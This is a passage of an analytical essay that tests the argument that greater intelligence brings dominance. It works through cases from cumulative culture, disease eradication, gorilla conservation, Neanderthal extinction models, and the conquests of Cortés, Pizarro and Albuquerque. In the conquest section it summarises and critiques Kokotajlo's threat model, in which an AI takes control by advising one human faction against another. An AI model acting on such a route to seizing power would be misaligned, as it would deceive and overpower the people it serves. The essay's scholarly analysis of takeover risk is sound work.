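Intelligence and shared knowledge are hard to separate because the abilities behind them may have evolved together. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared zoo orangutans from Sumatra, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary ones from Borneo. The Sumatran apes were better at solving problems alone. If a species with more chances to learn from others also becomes better at thinking for itself, then culture makes individuals more intelligent as well as better informed.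 Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, argue that these mental abilities evolved because hunter-gatherers lived in small camps and moved often between them, which let ideas spread and combine.

Language probably made the biggest difference to how much knowledge people could pass on. Colagè and d'Errico worked out how people would have had to teach 103 Stone Age skills and customs, such as ways of making tools (*An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, 2025). They conclude that some form of explicit explanation existed at least 600,000 years ago, and that the tipping point for modern language came between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago.

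This helps the threshold reply, which had no independent way to locate its threshold. The ability to accumulate knowledge is a more definite candidate than general intelligence, and researchers can test for parts of it in children and apes. But people who crossed this threshold gained little power for tens of thousands of years, and most of what they eventually gained came from the work of millions of others. If the cognitive account is right, a mind far better than a human's at reasoning but no better at learning from others would become very powerful, whereas the cultural account implies it would be more like the Stone Age genius. No animal or person has had such a mind, so neither prediction has been tested.

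### Species that people can't get rid of

Humans have less control over some other species than over large mammals. Cities have fought rats for centuries without getting rid of them. Malaria, which mosquitoes spread, kills around 600,000 people a year. Yet people have eradicated two diseases: smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared gone in 1980, and rinderpest, a cattle disease declared gone in 2011. In the 1890s, rinderpest killed most of the cattle in large parts of Africa and caused severe famines.

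Intelligence can't explain why humans eradicated smallpox but not malaria, because neither pathogen has any and human intelligence was the same in both cases. The first factor is how fast the pathogen replaces its losses. If each infected person would infect R others when nobody is immune, a vaccine has to protect a share 1 − 1/R of the population to make the disease die out. For smallpox, R was about 5, so the share was about 80 percent. For malaria, R can exceed 100 in the worst-affected places, so the share there would be more than 99 percent, and the existing vaccines give only partial and temporary protection.

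Rats have a similar advantage. If a rat population can triple in a year, it still grows by 20 percent a year when exterminators kill 60 percent of it annually. The same rate of killing would wipe out almost any large mammal.

An organism is also much harder to eliminate if it has somewhere to hide. Smallpox infected only humans, and nearly every case produced a visible rash, so health workers could find patients and vaccinate the people around them. Yellow fever has a good vaccine too, but early hopes of eradicating it ended when researchers discovered that the virus also lives in forest monkeys. Rinderpest infected wild buffalo but couldn't persist for long without cattle. A campaign in the 1960s and 1970s nearly eliminated it from Africa but stopped too early, and the disease spread again from the few places where it had survived. The later campaign succeeded partly because a new vaccine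 didn't need constant refrigeration and herders in remote areas could learn to give it.

People can eliminate a species from some places but not others. *Anopheles gambiae*, the main African malaria mosquito, reached Brazil around 1930 and caused a disastrous epidemic. Thousands of workers found and poisoned its breeding pools, and by 1940 they had eliminated it from the country. Nobody has come close to doing so in Africa, where it lives almost everywhere. People have also cleared the rats from South Georgia, an island about 170 kilometres long, by dropping poisoned bait from helicopters. New Yorkers can't do the same, because their rats live inside their buildings and eat what they throw away, and they would have to harm themselves to get at them.

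Eradicating a disease also takes cooperation, which intelligence doesn't guarantee. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the smallpox campaign during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. If one country had refused to take part, the virus could have persisted there and remained a threat to everyone.

### The gorillas themselves

Gorillas have none of the rat's advantages. A female usually has one baby every four to six years, gorillas are easy to track, and they need forest that people can use for other things. The two gorilla species each have two subspecies, and their population sizes differ enormously.

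| Subspecies | Most recent widely used estimate | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Western lowland | about 360,000 in 2013 | falling about 2.7 percent a year |
| Cross River | fewer than 300 | uncertain |
| Grauer's | about 6,800, published in 2021 | far below the 17,000 or so of the mid-1990s |
| Mountain | 1,063, from counts in 2015–2016 and 2018 | rising |

If western lowland gorillas have kept declining at that rate, about 250,000 are left in 2026. *Guns, germs, and trees*, the 2018 paper by Samantha Strindberg and colleagues that estimated the rate, lists the main threats in its title. Hunters kill gorillas for meat, often illegally, and logging roads make them easier to reach. Ebola killed an estimated 5,000 gorillas in one part of the Republic of Congo in 2002 and 2003. About 80 percent of western lowland gorillas live outside protected areas. Grauer's gorillas live in the eastern Democratic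 Republic of Congo, where years of war spread guns through the forest and miners hunted for food.

Gorillas are in danger because a small number of people profit from activities that harm them, and because a virus, which has no brain, is spreading through the same forests. Almost none of the people responsible are hostile to gorillas, and many governments forbid killing them. Human dominance here is a side effect, as it was when hunters killed the last mammoths, and it doesn't require humanity as a whole to have any particular goal.

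Mountain gorillas show how much a species' prospects can change when people want it to survive. In 1981 only about 254 were left in the Virunga mountains, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet. By 2016 there were 604. The rest of the world's 1,063 mountain gorillas live in and around Uganda's Bwindi forest. In 2018 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved mountain gorillas from "critically endangered" to "endangered".

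Ordinary protection may not have been enough. Martha Robbins and colleagues compared groups of Virunga gorillas from 1967 to 2008. Groups used to people, which guards could follow every day and vets could treat for injuries and illness, grew by 4.1 percent a year. The other groups, which lived in the same national parks but got less attention, shrank by 0.7 percent a year. Veterinary care accounted for up to 40 percent of the difference. Tourists, who pay $1,500 each for an hour with gorillas in Rwanda, help fund the protection.

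The gorillas became safer because humans came to want them protected and paid for guards, even though the gap in intelligence between the two species stayed as wide as ever. This is good evidence against the idea that a large gap in intelligence must end in elimination. But it gives little reason to think the weaker party has any control over the outcome, since gorillas can't hire the guards, raise the price of a permit or object if the money runs out. In June 2020, when the pandemic had stopped tourism, a poacher in Bwindi speared a well-known silverback called Rafiki, apparently while hunting smaller animals. A Ugandan court sentenced him to 11 years in prison.

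## Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Unlike gorillas, Neanderthals had spears, fire and clothing, and their brains were about as large as those of people today. Yet they vanished within several thousand years of modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) settling in Europe. This is the best-documented case of one intelligent species meeting another. If Neanderthals disappeared because modern humans were more intelligent, the second species argument would have a second confirming case, and a closer analogy than gorillas.

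### When the two species met

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from about 400,000 years ago. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) dates their disappearance to between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* reports that some survived in southern Iberia until about 36,000 years ago, but dates from that region are disputed because traces of modern carbon make old samples look too young.

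In 2014 Thomas Higham and colleagues estimated that Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped in Europe for 2,600 to 5,400 years. Archaeologists have since found modern human bones up to about 47,500 years old at Ranis in Germany, which makes the overlap longer, though it may have been brief in any one valley.

The two species also had children together. People whose ancestors come from outside Africa carry about 1 to 4 percent Neanderthal DNA, according to *Faster inference of complex demographic models from large allele frequency spectra*, and many recent estimates are near 2 percent. Two genetic studies from late 2024 dated most of this interbreeding to between roughly 50,000 and 43,000 years ago. Amadei and colleagues cite evidence that modern human DNA had already entered Neanderthal populations 200,000 to 250,000 years ago.

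Several groups of modern humans reached Eurasia before the successful expansion and left no lasting population. Some lived in what is now Israel between about 120,000 and 90,000 years ago, and Neanderthals occupied the area afterwards. At Mandrin cave in southern France, Ludovic Slimak and colleagues found a modern human child's tooth about 54,000 years old, in a layer between Neanderthal layers. The people of Ranis have no known living descendants, and neither does a man from Romania who lived about 40,000 years ago and had a Neanderthal ancestor four to six generations back.

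These failures make it unlikely that intelligence alone was enough. Neanderthals reoccupied Mandrin only about 10,000 years before modern humans occupied the whole continent, and human brains are unlikely to have improved much in that time. The early groups were probably small, and small founding groups often die out whatever their abilities, as the introductions of birds and fish showed.

### Were modern humans cleverer?

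The best-known genetic evidence that Neanderthal brains differed from ours concerns a gene called TKTL1. Nearly all living people have a version that differs from the Neanderthal one by a single amino acid, a building block of the protein. In 2022 Anneline Pinson, Wieland Huttner and colleagues put the modern version into mouse and ferret embryos, whose brains then produced more of the cells that generate neurons. When they put the Neanderthal version into lab-grown human brain tissue, it produced fewer of these cells. They concluded that modern humans probably grew more neurons in the frontal part of the brain than Neanderthals did.

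Roberto Herai and colleagues replied in 2023 that some people alive today carry the older version of the gene. Pinson and colleagues answered that they already knew this, that such people are rare and have no obvious cognitive problems, and that the effect of the change on adult brains is a separate question. Their answer greatly weakens the case that the gene explains the Neanderthals' extinction. The experiments are good evidence about how embryos grow neurons, but they provide very little evidence about who would have been better at planning a hunt.

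In 2014, Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks reviewed archaeological claims that Neanderthals were inferior to modern humans, including that they had worse weapons, a narrower diet and no symbolic culture. They found no support for these claims when they compared Neanderthals with modern humans of the same period. Many earlier comparisons had used modern humans who lived thousands of years later, so the differences could reflect later inventions rather than greater intelligence. The two species may still have differed in language or memory, since such differences might leave no trace in stone and bone.

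Around the time of the replacement, population densities in many parts of Europe rose by a factor of 2 to 10, tools became more complex, and art became much more common. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, suggest that this burst of culture may have resulted from the two species meeting, because new neighbours and new places bring new ideas. In the Levant, the eastern Mediterranean region where the two species had met earlier, their tools were indistinguishable before the replacement. The full set of new tools and art did not reach Siberia, East Asia and Australia until 10,000 to 20,000 years later. If modern humans had brought this culture out of Africa because they had better minds, it should have appeared along their whole route.

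### A threshold in shared knowledge

Modern humans could have had better tools and organisation without better brains. *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) modifies the Lotka–Volterra equations for two competing species so that each species' level of culture changes with its population. A larger population can maintain more skills, which allow it to feed more people. In the model, a small group of modern humans with a higher level of culture can eliminate a larger Neanderthal population. Popular Archaeology's *Study suggests how modern humans drove Neanderthals to extinction* adds that the modern human group can be smaller if its cultural advantage is larger.

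Marcus Feldman, who helped develop the model, told his university that a mutation in the human brain didn't necessarily cause the Neanderthals' disappearance (Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016)). But the model also works if modern humans were better learners than Neanderthals, so it can't be used to determine whether they were.

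A newer version shows how the threshold works when both species have exactly the same abilities. In *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* (Kumata, Kadowaki and Wakano, October 2026), land supports 20 people per unit of area if few of them have advanced skills, and 50 if enough do. Half of each population learns the skills, and the switch to 50 requires more than 13 skilled people, so a species needs a density above 26. Each person takes up half as much room for the other species as for their own. (The units are arbitrary, because only the ratios between these densities affect the outcome.)

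| Stage | Neanderthal density | Modern human density |
|---|---|---|
| Before contact | 20 | 0 |
| After the first wave | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| After the second wave | 0 | 50 |

In the first wave, modern humans spread thinly and share the land with Neanderthals. Neither species reaches a density of 26, so neither has advanced skills there. The second wave spreads from a region where modern humans are already dense. Migrants push the density in the neighboring region above 26, the land there starts to support 50 modern humans, and the process repeats further on. Those 50 take up as much room as 25 Neanderthals would. At the Neanderthals' level of skill, the land can feed only 20, so the Neanderthals die out.

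With illustrative values for birth rates and movement, the first wave travels 0.96 kilometres a year and the second 0.2. The first wave would reach a place 1,000 kilometres from the start after about 1,040 years and the second after about 4,900, leaving almost 3,900 years of coexistence. That is close to the overlap in Europe, but Kumata and colleagues chose the values to explain the model, not to test it.

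The second wave can also get stuck when it leaves a narrow corridor, because people spread out into open land and their density falls below the threshold. In the example, any corridor narrower than about 29 kilometres stops the wave, and raising the required number of skilled people from 13 to 14 increases that width to 80 kilometres. Kumata and colleagues think this may be why a technique for making small stone blades spread from the Levant into the Sinai Peninsula but not on into Africa, though people in Africa may instead have preferred their own tools.

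The model doesn't explain why modern humans started above the threshold and Neanderthals below it. The two species are otherwise identical in the model, so swapping their starting densities would make the Neanderthals win.

### Too few to last

Neanderthals may have died out because there were so few of them, even without a rival. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* with a model that left out modern humans. They used software that conservation biologists use for endangered animals, and assumed that Neanderthals had the birth rates of recent hunter-gatherers. They simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 people over 10,000 years, running each setting ten times.

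Inbreeding alone threatened only the populations that started with 50 people. The bigger danger was the *Allee effect*, which is a fall in a population's growth when its members are few, for instance because they struggle to find mates. The model represents it as

share of women who give birth in a year = 0.33 × N / (N + A)

where N is the population size and A is the strength of the effect. With no effect, A is 0 and a woman gives birth every three years. With 1,000 people and A at 301, the share falls to 0.25, or one birth every four years, and the population died out in all ten runs. With A at 200 the interval is 3.6 years, and chance decided whether the population survived.

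Average birth intervals among recent hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so a four-year interval is ordinary. Vaesen and colleagues take this as a sign that little would have been needed to drive the Neanderthals extinct. But some populations survive with intervals of four years or more, presumably because fewer of their children die. Nobody has measured A for Neanderthals, or even for modern humans. Estimates of the Neanderthal population range from 5,000 to 150,000 in the studies that *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* compares.

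Timing is a more serious problem. *Living on the edge* (2019), another population modeling study, estimated that Neanderthals had a 20 percent chance of dying out within 10,000 years at average birth and death rates. If that risk had applied throughout the 350,000 years before modern humans settled in Europe, the Neanderthals' chance of surviving that long would have been 0.8^35, or about 1 in 2,500. Either the real risk was much lower, or the Neanderthals survived against those odds and then happened to die out around the time modern humans arrived. Vaesen and colleagues suggest, more plausibly, that modern humans settled between Neanderthal groups and cut them off from one another. If so, modern humans contributed to the extinction even if they never competed with Neanderthals for food.

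DNA evidence published in 2026 counts against inbreeding as a general cause of the extinction. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) describes an analysis of 27 Neanderthals from Belgium and France who lived between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago. Their DNA showed almost no mating between close relatives, even first cousins. Benjamin Peter, one of the researchers, said the population "does not seem to be dying out". *Some of the last surviving Neanderthals were remarkably diverse* (Choi, 2026) also reports surprisingly high genetic diversity among Neanderthals in north-western Europe.

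*Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026), however, finds that late Neanderthals across Europe were genetically very similar, because most descended from one expansion that began in south-western France about 65,000 years ago. The study relied on DNA inherited only from mothers. A population can descend from few maternal lines and still be large enough, thousands of years later, for people to avoid mating with their cousins. But some late groups were small and isolated, such as that of Thorin, a Neanderthal from Mandrin whose lineage had apparently been isolated for about 50,000 years.

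### Replacement without any advantage

Kolodny and Feldman showed that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals even if neither species was better at anything. Suppose Europe has room for 100 bands, all of them Neanderthal at first. Every so often a band dies out, and a new band splits off from one of the others and takes the empty territory. Occasionally, a band of modern humans from Africa takes it instead.

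If all bands are equally good at surviving, chance alone determines which one eventually becomes the ancestor of every band in Europe. A lone modern human band has a 1 in 100 chance of being that ancestor, so its line will probably disappear. But more bands keep coming from Africa. After 69 of them have gained a territory, the chance that at least one will take over is about 50 percent, and after 300 it is about 95 percent. New arrivals can replace modern humans each time they die out in Europe, but nobody is left to replace the Neanderthals once they disappear.

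In this version nobody migrates to Africa, so modern humans are certain to win eventually, even if Africa's population is small. If bands move in both directions, the larger population has the advantage. It sends out more bands, and each has a better chance of taking over because the population it enters is smaller. Its odds of winning therefore rise with roughly the square of the population ratio. If Africa had twice as many bands as Europe, modern humans would win about 80 percent of the time. If Africa had ten times as many, the chances would be equal only if Neanderthal bands were 100 times as likely to migrate as modern human bands.

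The failed early arrivals of modern humans in Eurasia fit this model well. Under the model, modern humans would sometimes have gained ground there and lost it again, which would be very unlikely if they had always had a strong advantage.

Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, argue that modern humans probably had an advantage over Neanderthals. They simulated a line of 50 Neanderthal and 50 modern human bands, with the two species competing for vacant territories at the border. When each species had a 50 percent chance of winning a vacant territory, each was equally likely to take over the whole line. When modern humans had a 52 percent chance, an advantage too small for archaeologists to detect, they almost always took it over.

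Their strongest objection to pure chance is that it takes too long. Each territory in their line changed hands about 2,500 times before one species won, which would take 50,000 years if a band lasted 20 years. But this number depends heavily on how the territories are arranged. In a version by Kolodny and Feldman that also had 100 bands, but in a much shorter chain, the median was only 28 changes per territory. Real bands in Europe weren't arranged in a line, so the objection is weaker than it looks. It still has some force, because Kolodny and Feldman's main test assumed that the species coexisted for 12,000 years, and a shorter overlap leaves less time for chance to eliminate one of them.

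Shultz and colleagues also suspect that the assumptions about migration hide an advantage, since something must explain why modern humans could move into Neanderthal territory but Neanderthals couldn't move into theirs. That argument is fair for one-way migration, and nobody has found Neanderthal bones or tools in Africa. It is less convincing for population size, because a species can be more numerous if it lives somewhere better. Africa is about three times as large as Europe, and ice sheets and tundra covered much of northern Europe at the time.

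Even if modern humans had an advantage, it needn't have been cognitive. Shultz and colleagues say that Neanderthals could have been as sophisticated as modern humans, or more so, and still lost. Harmful mutations build up more easily in small populations, and in one genetic simulation they cite, this left Neanderthals only 63 percent as fit as modern humans. On their scale, that gives modern humans a 61 percent chance of winning each vacant territory, far more than they would need to replace the Neanderthals.

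### Absorption

Modern humans could also have absorbed the Neanderthals by having children with them. In the model by Amadei and colleagues, small groups of modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal communities, and modern human genes replace almost all the Neanderthal genes over 10,000 to 30,000 years. Neither species has any advantage in the model, but modern humans are so numerous that newcomers keep arriving.

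A small, steady flow of newcomers could have replaced almost all Neanderthal ancestry. If 1 percent of the parents in each generation were newcomers, 99 percent of the Neanderthal share would remain after one generation and 0.99^400, or about 1.8 percent, after 400 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is 10,000 years. Half the flow would take about twice as long. For the same replacement to happen in 5,000 years, newcomers would have to make up 2 percent of parents.

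If Neanderthals disappeared mainly because modern humans absorbed them through interbreeding, the last Neanderthals should have had a lot of recent modern human ancestry. In 2018 Mateja Hajdinjak and colleagues found no such ancestry in five Neanderthals who lived between about 47,000 and 39,000 years ago. The sample is small, but it suggests that children of mixed parentage mostly grew up among modern humans. Absorption probably removed some Neanderthals from their own population, which would have hurt it if it was small, but this was probably not the main reason they disappeared.

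### Climate or competition

Europe's climate swung sharply between warm and cold during this period, but the Neanderthals had survived earlier cold periods. In 2020, the climate scientist Axel Timmermann simulated Neanderthals and modern humans moving across Eurasia as the climate changed. He found that neither abrupt climate change nor interbreeding could account for the Neanderthals' rapid disappearance. Only competition explained it, according to Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*.

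In Timmermann's model, modern humans had to be much better at getting food, but he didn't specify why. Better hunting, resistance to disease or having more children would all fit the model. The model also has no random births and deaths, so it can't rule out explanations that depend on chance. Still, competition is ecologically plausible. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) found that the two species had similar niches, so even a small advantage could have been decisive.

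The newest model, from November 2026, suggests that climate and competition together caused the extinction. Marco Vidal-Cordasco, Guillermo Rodríguez-Gómez and Ana Marín-Arroyo used climate simulations and animal remains to estimate how much food was available in Europe in each millennium from 55,000 to 27,000 years ago (RexMolón's *Extinción de los neandertales*). They then ran 15,520 simulations of the people living there. *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) reports that climate rarely wiped out the Neanderthals unless the incoming modern human population grew large.

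Cold spells would shrink a Neanderthal population, which could normally recover when the weather improved. Once modern humans occupied the places where it would have recovered, the losses became permanent. ABC Color's *Un estudio vincula la expansión del Homo sapiens con la desaparición neandertal* (2026) adds that groups connected to other groups survived environmental changes better. This explanation is close to what Vaesen and colleagues had proposed, and it accounts for the timing, which small numbers and climate alone can't explain.

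### What would settle it

Modern humans very probably contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance, since otherwise its timing would be a remarkable coincidence. The most likely reasons are that modern humans were more numerous and their groups were better connected, and better tools may also have helped. But a cognitive gap isn't established, and none of the models depends on one. The case therefore gives much less support than people usually assume to link 1, from greater cognition to greater power. It also gives little reassurance about link 2, because one species can eliminate another without being more intelligent or intending to do it.

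Some finds would help to decide between the explanations.

| Possible find | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Many late Neanderthals with recent modern human ancestors | Absorption |
| Neanderthals dwindling across Europe before modern humans arrived | Small numbers or climate |
| Modern humans becoming common in a region and then rare again, several times | Replacement by chance |
| Modern humans spreading thinly at first, then becoming numerous as new tools appear and Neanderthals vanish | A threshold in shared knowledge |
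| Modern humans gaining ground steadily wherever the two species met | A consistent advantage of some kind |

Researchers can now recover human DNA from the dirt on cave floors, so they can find out who lived in a cave even if nobody left bones there. That should make the first three rows much easier to check.

Whether modern humans were cleverer will be harder to settle. Geneticists would have to show what variants such as TKTL1 do in adults, and archaeologists would have to find differences between groups that lived at the same time in similar places. Even proof that modern humans were cleverer wouldn't show that intelligence decided the outcome. The strongest evidence would be a region where modern humans repeatedly arrived in small numbers, with tools no better than the Neanderthals', and still displaced them each time. Mandrin doesn't fit that pattern, because Neanderthals returned there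 after modern humans had arrived.

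## Why some human societies conquered others and some failed

Nobody has shown that the Spaniards who conquered Mexico were innately more intelligent than the Aztecs, or that innate intelligence differed between any of the other opponents described here. Conquests between human societies therefore can't test whether greater intelligence brings power. They can test whether a modest lead in technology, information and strategy is enough to defeat a much larger opponent. This matters for AI because people who expect a smarter machine to take control think it would do so through these advantages.

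### Three quick conquests

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, argued in a 2020 essay for AI Impacts that a small force can sometimes conquer a much larger society. He cites three Spanish and Portuguese expeditions from the early 16th century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's trade.

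Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of the Europeans' success. Steel armour, horses and guns were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but gunpowder was scarce and men in armour could still be killed. Albuquerque's enemies already had guns, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, even though they would have known the country much better. He therefore credits the Europeans with better strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to practice. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent a century seizing African ports, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

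But the thought experiment doesn't isolate strategy, because the 500 warriors would have lacked other things besides practice. They would have had no equivalent of the ships from the Caribbean that kept bringing Cortés more soldiers and horses. They would also have come from one of the region's rival cities, so the other cities would have had old reasons to distrust them.

The technical lead may also have been larger than Kokotajlo suggests. When Pizarro ambushed the emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, his 168 men killed perhaps 2,000 people without losing one of their own, though most of those killed were unarmed. Steel swords, cavalry and disciplined infantry had developed in the Old World over thousands of years, and some military historians think they gave Europeans an overwhelming advantage in open battle. If so, the conquests of Mexico and Peru are evidence of what a large lead can do and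 don't show that a modest lead is enough.

Kokotajlo concludes that an AI could take over without godlike technology or a large share of the world's resources, perhaps by advising one human faction against another. He says only that such conquests are "occasionally possible", so failed attempts don't refute him, but they can show how often a small force with a lead wins and what else it needs.

### How Tenochtitlan fell

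Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, had more than 200,000 people and stood on an island in a lake. The force Cortés led against it changed enormously in size over two years.

| Date | Spaniards | Local allies | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1519 | about 500 | none yet | Cortés landed |
| June 1520 | 1,000–2,000 | about 12,000 | The Aztecs drove him out of the city |
| May 1521 | about 1,000 | 80,000–200,000 | The final siege began |

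Soon after landing, Cortés met the Totonacs, a coastal people under Aztec rule. According to Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, they told him about Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had failed to conquer. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards for about 20 days before agreeing to a truce. Cortés then entered Tenochtitlan as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and tried to rule through him.

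In spring 1520 the governor of Cuba sent about 900 men under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, whose expedition was illegal. Cortés left part of his force in the capital, marched to the coast, defeated Narváez in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. When he got back, the city was in revolt. On the night of 30 June his army fought its way out, losing between 800 and 1,200 Spaniards and about 4,000 Tlaxcalans.

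This defeat is the best evidence of what the Spaniards could do with limited local help. They had guns, steel, horses and more men than when they landed, but lost more than a third of their combined army in one night. Tlaxcala sheltered the survivors, although the Aztecs were trying to unite the region against the Spaniards.

Cortés returned in 1521 with 13 boats to control the lake and a vast army of allies. The historian Matthew Restall reports in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Spaniards made up less than 1 percent of the attackers. In late June the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards and captured 68, and tens of thousands of the allies went home. By July hunger, disease and house-to-house fighting had worn the defenders down. The allies returned in large numbers, and the city surrendered on 13 August.

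In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo judges that the conquest would have been impossible without Native allies. Tlaxcala supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, refuge, and knowledge of the land and of how the Aztecs fought. Carballo also told *Discover* that Native people were coaching Cortés "all the time". That weakens Kokotajlo's explanation, because some of the diplomatic skill he credits to the conquistadors belonged to the people advising them. Cortés still showed skill in choosing whose advice to take.

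The allies had good reasons to help. The Aztec empire taxed the cities it defeated and mostly left their rulers in place, so Tlaxcala could expect to replace Tenochtitlan and run a similar system. But Spain was building an empire that controlled its subjects directly. The Tlaxcalans seem to have misjudged what the Spaniards wanted, and hardly anyone in Mexico knew what Spanish rule had done to the people of the Caribbean. The Spaniards knew how such partnerships tended to end, which may have been their most useful advantage in information.

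The Spaniards' alliances weren't simply luck, though, because their technical lead helped them attract allies. Tlaxcala changed sides only after seeing the Spaniards fight, and many allies left when the Spaniards were losing and returned when they were winning. This fits the view of those who defend the second species argument, who expect intelligence to produce other advantages. But the lead attracted allies in Mexico because many cities already wanted to be rid of the Aztecs.

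The conquest also continued long after the capital fell. When the city surrendered, about a thousand Spaniards were present, and Restall thinks that Tlaxcala and another city, Tetzcoco, were better placed than the Spaniards to dominate the region. Fighting in and around the former empire continued until 1547. In Peru, an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572, 40 years after Pizarro arrived.

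### What smallpox did

Smallpox reached the Mexican mainland with Narváez's fleet in April or May 1520 (McCaa 1994, *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*). It didn't reach the capital, Tenochtitlan, until September or October, so it can't explain how Cortés entered the city, seized Moctezuma or won over Tlaxcala. But it may well explain how his army recovered from a heavy defeat and won.

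Historians disagree about how many people the epidemic killed. Francis Brooks argued that it was mild, about as harmful as smallpox was in Europe. McCaa checked the accounts in Spanish and in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, and found that Brooks had misread some of them. McCaa thinks the disease was several times as deadly as in Europe but killed less than half the population. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* estimates that it killed one fifth to one third of the population, or 5 to 8 million people, within six months. The figure in millions assumes a population of 25 million, which is also disputed.

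Even after losing a third of its people, the region would have had thousands of inhabitants for every Spaniard. The deaths of rulers may have mattered more than the total number of deaths. Cuitláhuac, who had driven Cortés out, died of smallpox after 80 days in power. New Aztec rulers normally raided subject towns to enforce their obedience, but his young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no time to do so. In a letter to the king of Spain, Cortés wrote that chiefs were dying and that their people wanted him to appoint replacements. The epidemic weakened the Aztec alliance and let Cortés put friendly rulers in charge of other cities.

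Disease probably had its most important effect in Peru before Pizarro arrived. An epidemic, usually identified as smallpox, killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir in the 1520s. Two of his other sons then fought a civil war. One of them, Atahualpa, had only just won when the Spaniards appeared, and the losing side had good reason to welcome them.

*Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes* attributes the fall of Tenochtitlan more to smallpox than to any Spanish strategy. Kokotajlo objects that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and that he still had to fight his way into the city against a huge army. He is right that an epidemic alone isn't enough for outsiders to take over a country. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) says the Black Death killed about half the people of western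 Europe. Yet no small band of foreigners took over a kingdom there. But in Mexico, most of the Spaniards were immune to smallpox because they had survived it as children.

Later epidemics helped Spain keep control of Mexico by leaving its former allies with far fewer people to resist Spanish rule. Acuna-Soto and colleagues estimate that outbreaks beginning in 1545 and 1576 killed another 7 to 17 million people there. They suspect a local virus, with drought and forced labour making the outbreaks worse.

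When readers brought up disease, Kokotajlo suggested that it helped the conquistadors mainly by causing chaos they could exploit. If so, he wrote, a moderate lead combined with chaos can let a tiny group dominate a large region. This narrower conclusion fits Mexico and Peru well. It is also less alarming, because it applies only when the larger side is already in disorder.

### The sea and the land

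Albuquerque is Kokotajlo's best counterexample to the claim that disease explains the conquests. Epidemics played no part in his success, and Imperial & Global Forum's *Conquerors* (2016) likewise notes that he managed without their "invisible aid". He also did not benefit from a civil war as large as the Inca one.

In *Gunboat Diplomacy*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman attributes the Portuguese success to what they were trying to take. Europeans had a military advantage at sea, but no general one on land in Asia or Africa until the late 1700s. Their ships carried heavy cannons that could hole an enemy ship at the waterline, while Asian crews mostly used smaller guns against people. European hulls, built for the rough North Atlantic, could withstand those guns. Better rigging let European ships sail closer to the wind, so they could often choose when to fight and when to leave. They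 lost much of this advantage close to shore and in rivers, where local forces beat them fairly regularly.

The Portuguese used their lead to run what Sharman calls a protection racket. They required every ship in the Indian Ocean to buy a pass and attacked those without one. They never had enough ships to enforce this everywhere, but in 1518 the king of Portugal received more money from spices than from the whole of Portugal.

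The great Asian empires could have challenged Europeans at sea but mostly didn't try. In the early 1400s, Ming China had sent fleets carrying up to 26,000 men as far as East Africa, then lost interest. The Mughals, who ruled most of India from the later 16th century, found it cheaper to bribe Europeans than to build a navy against them. A ruler in Gujarat dismissed wars at sea as "merchants' affairs". In terms of coexistence theory, their niches overlapped little, because the Portuguese lived on sea trade and the empires mainly on land taxes.

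Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that before the Industrial Revolution Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful states. Carvalhal, Murteira and de Jesus report in *Moving Beyond the Military Revolution* that non-Europeans made up most of the troops in most Portuguese colonies. The Portuguese commander Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 with the help of Timoji, a local privateer who had encouraged him to attack it.

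Kokotajlo's third case, Albuquerque, is still some evidence. In 1511 he captured Malacca, an independent state with far more people than he had soldiers. His success shows that a small force can gain great wealth from a lead in one place that matters, even without an epidemic. It doesn't show that such a force could have conquered the Ottomans or Ming China, which the Portuguese didn't attempt.

### The attempts that failed

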